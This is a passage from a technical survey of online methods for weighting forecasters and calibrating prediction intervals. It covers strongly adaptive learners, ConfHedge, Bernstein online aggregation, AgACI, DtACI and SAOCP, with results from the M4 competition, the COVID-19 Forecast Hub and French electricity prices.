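The second layer has to discover which of these learners to trust. A learner with lifetime d has a learning rate of 1/√d, or 1/2 if that is smaller, and this is also its starting weight. After each round, the second layer multiplies its weight by

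1 + learning rate × (combiner's loss − learner's loss).

A learner with lifetime 64 that beats the combiner by 0.2 gains 2.5% in weight, while one with lifetime 4 gains 10%. Short-lived learners need larger steps because they have little time to gain weight.

The number of learners active in round t is log₂ t rounded down, plus one, which gives 10 in round 1,000 and 20 in round 1,000,000. Bhatnagar and colleagues use a variant in SAOCP, their method for calibrating one forecaster's intervals. SAOCP starts one learner each round and sets its lifetime to a fixed multiple of the largest power of two that divides the round number.

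Any stretch of rounds can be split into a few pieces, each the full lifetime of one learner. Rounds 101 to 200, for example, split into pieces of 1, 2, 8, 16, 64, 8 and 1 rounds. In such a split, the lengths at least halve at each step away from the longest piece, except possibly at the first step to its right. If the regret on a piece is proportional to the square root of its length, the seven regrets add up to about 21 units, compared with 10 for a single piece of 100 rounds. Longer stretches need more pieces, but the ratio of their total regret to that of a single piece covering the same stretch stays below a fixed constant.

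For K forecasters, the resulting regret on any stretch of τ rounds that ends in round s is of the order

(√(ln K) + log s) × √τ.

This also covers sequences with switches, since each stretch between switches can have its own best forecaster. With m stretches, the total regret grows like √(mT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is close to the bound for fixed share, but the algorithm doesn't require an estimate of m.

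The constants in the bound are too large for it to be informative on short runs. In the example, one term of the bound for rounds 101 to 200 is already above 2,000, although the regret there can't exceed 100. The theorem does establish how regret grows with the length of a stretch.

In 2017 Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues improved the dependence on T from √τ × log T to √(τ × log T). They replaced the second layer's update with coin betting. Imagine that each learner comes with a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the learner beating the combiner. Let g be the combiner's loss minus the learner's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. As Bhatnagar and colleagues write the rule,

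next bet = (average of past g) × (1 + sum of past bets × their g).

The second bracket is the gambler's current wealth. The second layer weights learners by their bets, with a factor that favours learners that started earlier, and treats negative bets as zero. It also treats a negative g as zero while the gambler's bet is zero or negative.

If a learner beats the combiner by 0.2 in every round, its bets grow by 4% a round, from 0.2 to 0.208 to 0.216 and so on. With an advantage of 0.4, they grow by 16% a round. The learner's own record thus determines how fast it reacts, and nobody has to set a learning rate.

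All of these methods need every forecaster's loss in every round. Daniely and colleagues proved that strong adaptivity is impossible if the combiner is given only the loss of the forecaster it chose, because it would have to keep trying bad forecasters in case they had improved. That result does not apply here, because a combiner that receives all K intervals can compute all K losses once the outcome is known.

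### ConfHedge: AdaHedge with fixed share

Fixed share and the restarted learners of Daniely and colleagues assume that losses lie within a known range, but widths have no upper limit. V'yugin and Trunov (2018), in *Online Aggregation of Unbounded Losses Using Shifting Experts with Confidence*, deal with this by joining AdaHedge's learning rate to the sharing step. Their algorithm, ConfHedge, does three things after each round t:

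1. It updates the weights as Hedge does, with the current η.
2. It shares out a part σ = 1/(t + 1) of the total weight equally.
3. It sets the next η as AdaHedge does, except that 1 takes the place of ln K if ln K is below 1.

This method has no parameters for the user to set. In the 100 + 100 round example, B takes the lead within eight rounds of the swap, sooner than with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.01. Most of the speed comes from η, which is about 0.6 at that point. The method reacts more slowly to later switches because the shared part of the weight keeps shrinking, reaching one ten-thousandth by round 10,000.

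V'yugin and Trunov's regret bound is AdaHedge's bound with different constants, multiplied by (m + 2)(ln T + 1) for m switches. With s(t) and S again standing for the difference between the largest and smallest loss in round t and its maximum over the run, and K at least 3, it is

regret ≤ (m + 2)(ln T + 1) × [½ × √(ln K × (s(1)² + … + s(T)²)) + S × (2/3 × ln K + 1)].

For five forecasters, 1,000 rounds, one switch and a difference of 1 in every round, this gives 525. Fixed share with the best η and σ has a bound of 75, but choosing them requires knowing T, the range of the losses and the number of switches.

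ConfHedge also inherits AdaHedge's trouble with enormous and infinite widths, because the sharing step does nothing to raise η again after a spike.

The "Conf" stands for confidence, a number p between 0 and 1 that each forecaster can have and that sets how much its forecast counts in the current round. The update uses p times the forecaster's loss plus 1 − p times the combiner's, so a forecaster with p = 0 neither gains nor loses relative to the combiner. V'yugin and Trunov tested this on hourly electricity demand with 37 forecasters, most of them specialised by season, time of day and type of day. Letting p rise and fall gradually at the edges of each speciality gave a lower error than switching forecasters fully on and off, and both versions beat a single random forest that was always active. This makes only limited use of current information, because p came from the calendar and not from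 the forecasts.

Yusupova and colleagues used ConfHedge, with p = 1 throughout, to combine thousands of models of house prices in 13 UK regions. The forecasts were single numbers for the next quarter, evaluated from 1995 to 2017. Their mean squared error was on average 15% lower than that of a simple model that predicts from the previous quarter's growth, with reductions ranging from 1% in the South West to 28% in the North.

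The nearest competitor, an averaging method that weights models without discounting past performance, achieved 10%. It was more accurate than the new method in five of the 13 regions. Yusupova and colleagues also changed how each model adapts its own coefficients, so part of the five-point difference may come from that change rather than from ConfHedge.

### How the guarantees relate

A guarantee for restarting can also cover discounting. Discounted regret multiplies each round's contribution by λ for every round that has passed since. In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026) show that discounted regret against any fixed forecaster is a weighted average of the ordinary regrets on all stretches that end now. A stretch of τ rounds has weight (1 − λ) × λ^(τ−1), and the remaining weight goes to the whole run.

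Strongly adaptive algorithms have small regret on every stretch of consecutive rounds, so their discounted regret is also small for every discount factor λ simultaneously. With λ = 0.99, the bound is no larger than the one for a stretch of 100 rounds. For convex losses, the bound grows like √(log T / (1 − λ)). A user who cares about recent performance therefore doesn't have to choose λ before the run starts.

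Dynamic regret compares the combiner over the whole run with a sequence of decisions that may change in any round. An algorithm can do well on every stretch without doing well by this measure, as *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) shows with counterexamples. When the decision is a point in a ball and the comparison sequence moves a total distance of 1, regret can be optimal on every stretch while dynamic regret over T rounds grows like T^(3/5) instead of T^(1/2). Leaving out constants, that is 1,000 instead of 316 after 100,000 rounds.

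Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire showed in 2015 that the expected implication does hold for weights on K forecasters. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the set of possible decisions. The possible weights form a set with flat sides and corners, and Wang and colleagues extend Luo and Schapire's result to other sets of that kind when the losses are linear.

### The price of reacting fast

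If A stays better, Hedge with η = 0.1 has a total regret of about 7, however long the run. Fixed share with σ = 0.01 keeps 5% of the weight on B, which adds 0.05 to its regret each round and brings the total to about 507 after 10,000 rounds. A σ of 0.001 would reduce this to roughly 60, but B would then need 47 rounds to take over after a swap like the one in the example.

A combiner that forgets quickly also reacts to noise. Suppose one forecaster's intervals are narrower by 0.2 on average, and both forecasters' widths vary independently from round to round with a standard deviation of 2. If the variation is roughly normal, the forecaster with the narrower intervals on average will have the larger total width over the last 50 rounds about 31% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, this falls to about 1%. A combiner that forgets quickly will therefore keep switching between two such forecasters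 even though nothing has changed.

Changing decisions can itself be costly, for instance when each change requires a transaction. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for the distance between successive decisions. With restarted learners, the decision moves when the learners change their answers or the second layer changes its weights, so both layers must account for the penalty. If the losses change by at most one unit per unit of distance, the paper's regret bound on a stretch with a fixed comparison grows roughly like √(τ × (1 + c)), where c is the penalty per unit of distance. Setting c = 3 therefore roughly doubles the bound compared with no penalty.

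Reacting quickly can be worse than not reacting at all. If A and B swapped widths of 1 and 2 in every round, a combiner that followed the narrower forecaster of the previous round would always issue the interval of width 2. Fixed equal weights would give an average width of 1.5.

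## Equal and trained weights in competitions and public forecasts

Equal weights have often been hard to beat on real forecasts too. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, the simple average often outperforms more sophisticated schemes, and most explanations of the puzzle start from the error in estimating the weights. In much of this literature, "trained weights" are weights that depend on past performance.

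Suppose two forecasters each predict a single number, with independent, unbiased errors whose variances are 1 and 1.2. The best fixed weights are 0.545 and 0.455, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.55, so knowing the variances exactly would reduce the error variance by less than 1%.

In practice, the combiner has to estimate the variances. With 12 rounds of normally distributed errors, the estimated weight typically differs from the best one by about 0.14. This gives an expected error variance of about 0.59, which is 7% higher than with equal weights. Estimated weights do better than equal weights only after about 120 rounds. If the second forecaster's variance is 2 instead of 1.2, the best weights could reduce the error variance by 11%, and estimated weights do better after about seven rounds.

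Interval endpoints need even more history. Only one outcome in 20 should fall above a 95% quantile, so more often than not, 12 rounds will contain no such outcome. Methods that forget old losses also have fewer rounds to learn from. The review therefore recommends the simple average when there is little history. It adds that structural changes tend to hurt sophisticated schemes more than the simple average, although changing the weights over time is another possible response.

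Not everyone accepts this explanation. The review cites 2022 work by Ryan Zischke and colleagues, who found that in large samples the variability comes entirely from estimating the forecasters' own models, not from estimating the weights.

### Rules that need no record

Equal treatment of the forecasters still leaves a choice of how to merge their intervals. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017), in *Combining Interval Forecasts*, compared the simple average with several other rules that use no past performance. Applied to the three intervals from the earlier example, [10, 24], [13, 20] and [19, 40], the main ones give:

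| Rule | How it treats the endpoints | Result | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | averages all of them | [14, 28] | 14 |
| Median | takes the middle lower and middle upper endpoint | [13, 24] | 11 |
| Exterior trimming | drops the lowest lower and highest upper endpoint, then averages | [16, 22] | 6 |
| Interior trimming | drops the highest lower and lowest upper endpoint, then averages | [11.5, 32] | 20.5 |
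| Envelope | takes the lowest lower and highest upper endpoint | [10, 40] | 30 |

The median gives the same interval here as the equal-weight majority vote. This always happens when the number of forecasters is odd and all their intervals share a point.

Exterior trimming suits forecasters whose intervals are too wide, and interior trimming suits those whose intervals are too narrow. Gaba and colleagues tested the rules on 90% intervals from employees of a financial brokerage and from participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. No rule was best everywhere, and the ranking varied with how overconfident the forecasters were and how strongly their forecasts depended on one another.

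The choice of rule mattered a great deal early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few teams had a usable record. In *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) combined 36 teams' forecasts of cumulative deaths, though not every team forecast every week. They used forecasts from 16 successive weeks for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the whole country. The table gives the mean interval score for 95% intervals, measured in deaths. Lower scores are better.

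| Rule | Under 1,000 deaths (22 states) | 1,000 to 10,000 deaths (25 states) | Over 10,000 deaths (4 states and the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 175 | 948 | 11,872 |
| Median | 85 | 570 | 13,598 |
| Exterior trimming, 20% | 127 | 683 | 15,905 |
| Interior trimming, 20% | 183 | 1,056 | 11,123 |
| Envelope | 843 | 4,604 | 21,072 |

In the first group, the median, which doesn't use past performance, had half the average's score, probably because it ignores outlying forecasts. Both rules had close to 95% coverage in the first two groups. In the third group, the upper endpoints were generally too low, which helps explain why interior trimming did best there.

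### The M4 competition

The task in the 2018 M4 competition was to forecast 100,000 time series, with 95% intervals. Entrants forecast each series only once and had to estimate any weights from earlier data, so this was not an online problem.

Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Victor Richmond Jose (2020) examined 20 of the interval submissions. They concluded that the submissions estimated uncertainty poorly, according to Packt's *Conformal prediction for time series and forecasting*. Taylor and Taylor report that when Grushka-Cockayne and Jose combined intervals from statistical methods, the median and interior trimming gave the best results overall. The success of interior trimming suggests that many of the intervals were too narrow.

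*GROEC* (Fiorucci and Louzada, 2020) weighted three models by their accuracy on earlier parts of each series and came fifth for intervals. *A simple combination of univariate models* took the median of four models' intervals, without training any weights, and came sixth. The two entries also used different models, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the weights.

The runner-up in the competition trained weights for its point forecasts, but for its intervals it averaged the endpoints of three simple methods with equal weights. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) describes this entry and a later method that also trains the interval weights, using features of each series such as its trend or seasonality. The trained weights beat both the simple average and every individual method on the interval score. A rule learned from thousands of series uses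 far more data than weights estimated from the history of a single series.

Even a modest use of past accuracy can improve forecasts on one collection of series and worsen them on another. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) tested a rule that drops some forecasters based on their robustness, accuracy and diversity, then weights the rest equally. The score below is the interval score divided by the typical size of past changes in the series.

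| Series from | Score, all forecasters | Score, selected forecasters | Coverage, all | Coverage, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 20.9 | 21.9 | 87.5% | 82.7% |
| M3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| M4 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 90.9% | 89.5% |

Selection improved the score by 5% on M4 but made it 11% worse on M3, and it lowered coverage on all three.

### Trained weights in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

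The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had to choose between equal and trained weights while people were relying on its forecasts. It published weekly forecasts one to four weeks ahead, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, describe the experiments behind the choice. Their main trained method works as follows each week:

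1. It scores every forecaster by its weighted interval score over the last 12 weeks, relative to a baseline that projects the latest count forward.
2. It keeps the ten forecasters with the best relative scores.
3. It gives each of them a weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative score).
4. It takes the weighted median, or in another version the weighted mean, of the ten forecasts at each quantile level.

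Step 3 uses the Hedge formula, with a 12-week relative score in place of the cumulative loss and θ in place of the learning rate. The method resets θ each week to the value that would have given the combined forecast the best score over the same 12 weeks. At θ = 10, a forecaster with a relative score of 0.6 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a score of 0.8.

Ray and colleagues developed the methods on forecasts up to April 2021, where trained weights did better than equal ones for both cases and deaths. They then fixed the settings and evaluated new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. For deaths, trained weights still did better, and the weighted median beat the equally weighted median of all forecasters in nearly every week. For cases, trained weights did much worse. The weighted median's mean score was about 2,390 weekly cases per state worse than the equally weighted median's, and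 the weighted mean's was about 2,000 worse.

The difference came from how consistently the forecasters performed. Deaths follow cases, so a good model can use cases to predict a turn in deaths, and a few models stayed accurate throughout. Cases have no comparable early signal. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by far. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The trained weights shifted towards it just as its forecasts got worse. The same happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

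Forgetting faster would not necessarily have helped. Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight and found that they were only weakly related to the next week's best weights. Feedback is also delayed, because nobody can score a four-week-ahead forecast until four weeks later.

In a retrospective test, capping each forecaster's weight at 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the trained forecasts of cases, mostly near the peaks of waves. A cap of 0.1, which gives the ten selected forecasters equal weights, was too strict. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 or more made little difference because the weights were rarely that concentrated. Lower caps slightly reduced the coverage of the 95% intervals.

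In Europe, trained weights did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so in many countries few of the ten selected forecasters were available. The US Hub adopted trained weights for deaths in November 2021 and added the cap of 0.3 two months later.

Calibration remained a problem with either kind of weights. The combined forecasts of deaths tended to be too narrow, and the combined forecasts of cases tended to be too low. Taking the median or average of the forecasters' endpoints usually gives an interval of middling width, so it can't correct an error that most forecasters share.

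### Bernstein online aggregation

The Hub's method used a short window and a single set of weights for all quantile levels. Work on energy prices has mostly used a different algorithm, Bernstein online aggregation (BOA), which Olivier Wintenberger introduced in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (2014). Let d be a forecaster's loss minus the hedge loss, which is the weighted average of all forecasters' losses. After each round, BOA multiplies the forecaster's weight by

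exp(−η × d × (1 + η × d))

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Without the term in brackets this would be Hedge, since subtracting the same amount from everyone's loss leaves the weights unchanged. The extra term penalises variability. If η = 0.1 and d alternates between 1 and −1, the weight falls by 2% every two rounds, whereas under Hedge it would return to where it started.

The extra term also gives a more informative regret bound. As long as η × d never exceeds ½, the total weight before rescaling cannot grow. A forecaster's own weight therefore cannot exceed 1, and taking logarithms gives

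regret against that forecaster ≤ (ln K)/η + η × (sum of its d²).

The second term of Hedge's regret bound, ηT/8, grows every round, while BOA's stops growing once the combiner's losses match those of the forecaster it is compared with. The adaptive version of BOA sets a separate η for each forecaster and shrinks it as the sum of that forecaster's d² grows. Wintenberger also proved that the average of BOA's successive forecasts is optimal for independent, identically distributed data, the first such result for an online method.

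Researchers often combine BOA with the gradient trick, which lets it compete with the best fixed average of the forecasters, not just the best single one. Suppose two forecasters always put the 95% quantile at 20 and 30, and the outcome is always 25. The second has the lower pinball loss, so ordinary weighting would move towards 30, although equal weights would give exactly 25. The gradient trick replaces each forecaster's loss with its forecast times the slope of the pinball loss at the combined forecast. This slope is 0.05 when the combined forecast is above 25, which gives the forecaster at 30 the higher loss, and −0.95 when it is below 25, which gives the forecaster at 20 the higher loss. The weights therefore keep the combined forecast near 25.

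### Separate weights for each quantile

A forecaster can be good at one endpoint and bad at the other. Similarly, Berrisch and Ziel (2021) note in *CRPS Learning* that some forecasts of a whole distribution are better in the centre and others in the tails. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is, up to a constant, the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so they run BOA with separate weights at each level. They smooth the weights across levels with splines and prove that their method keeps optimal convergence rates.

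Separate weights for each quantile level can make the combined quantiles cross, a risk that *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) also notes. Suppose one forecaster puts the 90% and 95% quantiles at 20 and 22, and another puts them at 26 and 28. If the second has weight 0.9 at the 90% level but only 0.1 at the 95% level, the combined quantiles are 25.4 and 22.6. The 95% quantile is below the 90% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. This can't happen if each forecaster has the same weight at both levels.

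The usual fix is to sort the combined quantiles. Whatever the outcome, sorting two crossed quantiles lowers their total pinball loss by the difference in level times the size of the crossing. In this example, the reduction is 0.05 × 2.8 = 0.14. The two endpoints of an interval can also cross, but only if the forecasters' intervals have no point in common.

### French electricity prices in 2020 and 2021

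Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, tested BOA with separate weights for each endpoint in an unusually unstable market. They forecast the next day's price for five hours of the day throughout 2020 and 2021, using data from 2016 onward. The forecasters were five kinds of quantile model, each trained on up to seven lengths of data, from 90 days to about four years. BOA set their weights using pinball loss over all earlier rounds.

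Before September 2021, only two of the five kinds of model reached their target coverage, and afterwards none did. Online aggregation brought coverage much closer to the target. The best results came from calibrating each model with AgACI, which combines versions of ACI with different step sizes, and then aggregating the calibrated models with BOA. After September 2021, the resulting intervals were narrower than those from equal weights, with similar coverage. Dutot and colleagues present these comparisons as graphs, in which the results vary considerably, and the advantage in width over equal weights is based on only about four months of data.

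The weights changed abruptly at times that coincided with market events. At Easter 2020, when a public holiday during lockdown pushed prices far below zero, the change mainly affected the lower endpoint. In September 2020, when low wind and nuclear output caused price spikes, it affected the upper endpoint. For the widest intervals, random forests received most of the weight for the lower endpoint, and additive models, which extrapolate better to prices outside the range of past data, received most of it for the upper endpoint. Around October 2021, when all the forecasters were doing badly, the weights became almost equal.

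Dutot and colleagues see the differences between the endpoints as a reason to weight them separately. Ray and colleagues also tried separate weights for different quantile levels but found no strong or consistent gain. The amount of history may partly explain this contrast, since BOA could use up to two years of daily outcomes for each hour, while the Hub's method used 12 weekly outcomes for each state.

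## Weighting methods used to calibrate a single forecaster's intervals

Dutot and colleagues calibrated each of their models of French electricity prices with AgACI before combining them. AgACI is also a weighting method, but it weights only ACI runs that use the same forecaster with different step sizes. Researchers began using weighting this way in conformal prediction in 2022, to decide how fast one forecaster's intervals should widen after a miss rather than which forecaster to trust.

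### Why one step size is not enough

With a 90% target, ACI lowers its working value α(t) by 0.9γ after a miss and raises it by 0.1γ after a hit. If the forecaster's errors are normally distributed and suddenly grow by 57%, a 90% interval requires the 99th percentile of the old errors instead of the 90th, so α(t) has to fall from 0.1 to 0.01. This takes 0.09/γ more misses than a 10% miss rate would give. In a calm period α(t) should stay at 0.1, but hits and misses keep moving it, and its standard deviation is about √(0.045γ). The last column of the table gives the range within one standard deviation.

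| Step size γ | Extra misses after the jump | Percentile used in a calm period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90 | 89.3 to 90.7 |
| 0.005 | 18 | 88.5 to 91.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 85.3 to 94.7 |

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* that updating α(t) only adds width when the errors are exchangeable. For normal errors, the intervals were on average 1.6% wider with γ = 0.03 than with no updating, and 3.4% wider with γ = 0.05. But on a simulated series in which each error was 0.99 times the previous one plus noise, intervals without updating covered 72.6% of outcomes, and the misses came in long runs. Updating raised coverage to 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05.

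In one set of simulations, the best step size γ first rose with the dependence between errors, then fell when the dependence was very strong, because stable intervals work better when errors change slowly. Coverage alone won't reveal a bad step size. Susmann and colleagues add up the changes in interval width from round to round, and in their example with independent data this total increased significantly with γ while coverage stayed near its target.

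### AgACI: separate weights for the two endpoints

Zaffran and colleagues first tried a simple rule. In each round, they took the step sizes whose past coverage was at least 90% and used the one with the smallest average interval width so far. The resulting intervals covered too few outcomes, because a step size that has met the target with narrow intervals has done so partly by luck.

AgACI averages instead of selecting. A round goes as follows:

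1. Every ACI run issues an interval around the forecaster's prediction, using its own step size and its own α(t).
2. AgACI replaces any infinite endpoint with a fixed large value.
3. It averages the lower endpoints with one set of weights and the upper endpoints with another.
4. After the outcome, it updates both sets with BOA and the gradient trick, using the pinball loss at level α/2 for the lower endpoints and 1 − α/2 for the upper ones.

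Zaffran and colleagues tested AgACI with 30 step sizes on simulated series with varying dependence in the noise, using 500 series per setting. AgACI covered at least 89.8% of outcomes at every strength of dependence and had the smallest median width among the methods with valid coverage. However, the median width did not reflect how often the intervals were infinite. When they replaced infinite intervals with large finite ones and took the mean width, AgACI compared less well because it issued uninformative intervals more often.

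On hourly French electricity prices in 2019, AgACI's intervals were narrower than those made without updating. They contained the actual price slightly more often than the target rate and were slightly wider than those of ACI with a step size γ of 0.01 or 0.05, so someone who knew the right step size would have done slightly better with ACI alone. Zaffran and colleagues left open whether AgACI keeps ACI's guarantee of long-run coverage, which does not automatically carry over when interval endpoints are averaged.

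### DtACI: fixed share over step sizes

AgACI's weights depend on cumulative loss, so they have the weakness of Hedge described earlier. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, replaced them with fixed share. They first called their method FACI and later DtACI, for dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference. It runs ACI with eight step sizes, from 0.001 to 0.128, each double the one before. A round goes as follows:

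1. DtACI averages the runs' working values with the current weights and issues the interval at that level.
2. After the outcome, it computes β, the largest working value at which the interval would still have contained the outcome.
3. It gives each run a pinball loss. With a 90% target, this is 0.1 × (β − the run's working value) if the run covered the outcome, and 0.9 × (the run's working value − β) if it missed.
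4. It updates the weights as Hedge does, then shares out a part σ equally.
5. Each run updates its own working value after its own hit or miss.

Suppose β is 0.04, and two runs have working values of 0.08 and 0.02. The first run's interval missed the outcome, and its loss is 0.036. The second run's interval covered the outcome but was wider than necessary, and its loss is 0.002. Gibbs and Candès's formula gives an η of 2.76 for eight runs, which lowers the first run's weight by 9% relative to the second's.

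DtACI and AgACI behaved differently in a simulation with three phases. The mean of the data alternated between −0.075 and 0.075 in the first and last phases, and between −1.5 and 1.5 in the middle one. AgACI was slow to raise its average step size when the large shifts began and never lowered it after they ended, while DtACI adjusted to both changes. The two methods performed almost identically when the mean drifted smoothly, and AgACI was slightly better when the mean was constant because it could settle on one step size.

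The two methods differed less on real data. On the volatility of four stocks, Gibbs and Candès found nearly identical coverage, except for a short period around the financial crisis when AgACI reacted late on Fannie Mae. On COVID-19 cases in four large US counties, both methods corrected the swings in coverage that appeared when α(t) stayed fixed.

In 2022, Osbert Bastani and colleagues objected that ACI might reach its target only by overcorrecting, with intervals that are too wide after misses and too narrow after hits. If so, coverage would be too high when α(t) was small and too low when it was large. Gibbs and Candès later grouped the rounds of their stock data by α(t) and found coverage close to 90% in most groups.

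### What DtACI guarantees

DtACI's regret bound compares its pinball loss with that of the best working value in each round, which may change over time. The bound holds on any stretch of a length that the user has to fix beforehand, because the best η and σ depend on it. Gibbs and Candès chose 500 rounds, which gives σ = 0.001.

At that length, the constants are too large for the bound to be informative. The theorem assumes that the largest step size is above 1, whereas the largest in the experiments is 0.128. Even if the best working value never changes, the bound allows an excess loss of more than 0.7 per round, while the typical loss on calm data is about 0.045.

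Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of misses equals α if η and σ both shrink to zero. But shrinking them makes DtACI rely more on old data, which it was designed to avoid. Gibbs and Candès therefore recommend keeping both roughly constant, which gives up the exact guarantee. In all their examples, the resulting coverage error was too small to matter in practice.

### SAOCP: restarts instead of step sizes

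Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted a regret bound for stretches of every length at once. Suppose the radius needed to cover the outcome is 1 for the first half of a run and 100 for the second. The fixed radius with the lowest pinball loss over the whole run is 100. A method that always used 100 would therefore have zero regret over the whole run, although its intervals in the first half would be 100 times as wide as necessary. Its regret on the first half alone would be 9.9 per round.

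Their method, SAOCP (strongly adaptive online conformal prediction), sets the radius directly instead of choosing a percentile of past errors. Its learners use scale-free gradient descent (SF-OGD), which divides each step by a measure of all the steps so far:

new radius = radius + (D/√3) × (miss − α) / √(sum of (miss − α)² so far),

where D is the largest radius that could ever be needed. With 10% misses and D = 100, a miss adds about 17 to the radius after 100 rounds but only 1.7 after 10,000. If the needed radius jumped from 1 to 100 at that point, an old learner would need 58 misses in a row to catch up. A learner that started at the jump would need three.

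This is why SAOCP restarts learners, as the strongly adaptive methods described earlier do. A round goes as follows:

1. One new learner starts from the previous combined radius. Its lifetime is g times the largest power of two that divides the round number. With g = 8, the learner from round 96 lives for 256 rounds and the one from round 97 for eight.
2. SAOCP issues the weighted average of the living learners' radii. A learner that started in round i has a weight proportional to its bet, or zero if the bet is negative, divided by i² × (1 + log₂ i rounded down).
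3. After the outcome, SAOCP computes g* for each learner, which is the pinball loss of the combined radius minus the learner's own, divided by D.
4. From g*, the coin-betting rule described earlier gives the learner's next bet.

In the example, the new learner's radius is about 59 in its second round. If the combined radius is still 1, the learner's loss is 37 and the combined loss is 89, so g* is 0.52. Averaging this with the zero from the learner's first round gives a bet of 0.26.

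For a run of T rounds, the regret on every stretch of τ rounds is at most

15 × D × √(τ × (ln T + 1)).

DtACI can match this growth for one length but not for all lengths at once. The constant is again large, so with T = 10,000 the bound is lower than the largest possible regret only on stretches longer than about 2,800 rounds.

SF-OGD and SAOCP have weaker coverage guarantees than ACI. After T rounds, ACI's bound on coverage error shrinks like 1/T. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, SF-OGD's bound shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for ACI. For SAOCP, Bhatnagar and colleagues' general result covers only a version that picks one learner at random, and the error vanishes only if the weights and gradients are smooth enough.

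### SAOCP on time series and images

The main experiments used series from the M4 competition, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with 120 test rounds each. The table shows results on the 4,227 daily series for two forecasters, ARIMA and Prophet, which predicts from the date alone. "Worst error" is the largest gap between 10% and the share of misses in any 20 consecutive rounds. All figures are averages over the series.

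| Method | ARIMA: coverage | Width | Worst error | Prophet: coverage | Width | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentile of past errors | 89.6% | 0.122 | 0.290 | 59.9% | 0.349 | 0.614 |
| DtACI, percentiles | 88.6% | 0.101 | 0.259 | 76.7% | 0.344 | 0.397 |
| DtACI, radii | 89.1% | 0.103 | 0.243 | 86.6% | 0.352 | 0.210 |
| SF-OGD | 89.2% | 0.106 | 0.245 | 86.2% | 0.354 | 0.220 |
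| SAOCP | 87.5% | 0.093 | 0.238 | 86.7% | 0.349 | 0.172 |

With Prophet, most of the improvement in coverage came from setting the radius directly. This raised DtACI's coverage by ten percentage points, and switching to SAOCP added only 0.1 more, though SAOCP's worst error was smaller. One likely reason is that a percentile of past errors can't give a finite radius larger than the largest past error, which is a problem when a poor forecaster's errors keep growing. The choice between percentiles and radii is separate from the choice of weights, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) later adapted SF-OGD and SAOCP to percentiles.

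With ARIMA, SAOCP's intervals were about 10% narrower than those of DtACI on radii, but they covered fewer outcomes. If the errors were normally distributed, the lower coverage alone would make the intervals about 4% narrower.

The image experiments used a classifier that issues a set of possible labels for each picture. In one of them, the pictures alternated every 500 rounds between clean and heavily corrupted versions. Bhatnagar and colleagues plotted coverage over moving windows of 100 pictures. SAOCP and SF-OGD stayed closest to 90%, especially just after a change, and their label sets were similar in size to those of the other adaptive methods. On the smaller image collection, with 200 classes, SAOCP had slightly better local coverage than SF-OGD. On the larger one, with 1,000 classes, their coverage was similar and SAOCP tended to issue smaller sets. Because SF-OGD uses no weights,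 much of the result did not depend on weighting.

### Later comparisons

*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares weighting step sizes with using a single, more elaborate updating rule. That rule, conformal PID (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023), sets the radius from the latest misses, the accumulated excess of misses and a forecast of the next error. The paper benchmarks its own method, PID-Expert, against conformal PID, DtACI and a version of AgACI that averages working values instead of endpoints. Each cell in the table gives coverage and mean width. The last two rows use a neural network as the forecaster.

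| Data | DtACI | AgACI | Conformal PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, constant mean | 90.0%, 3.30 | 90.0%, 3.30 | 90.0%, 3.41 |
| Simulated, drifting mean | 90.6%, 5.80 | 90.3%, 5.69 | 89.9%, 5.08 |
| Simulated, jumping mean | 90.3%, 4.53 | 90.1%, 4.44 | 90.0%, 4.26 |
| Bicycle trips per hour | 89.4%, 334 | 90.3%, 349 | 89.9%, 355 |
| Electricity demand (1,000 kWh) | 89.9%, 83.4 | 89.9%, 83.8 | 89.9%, 85.5 |

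When the simulated mean drifted, DtACI's intervals were 14% wider than Conformal PID's. In the simulation with jumps, both ACI-based methods covered too many outcomes for a long time after the shifts became small again. On the two real datasets, however, DtACI's intervals were 6% and 2% narrower than Conformal PID's, so the simulations do not show which approach is better in practice.

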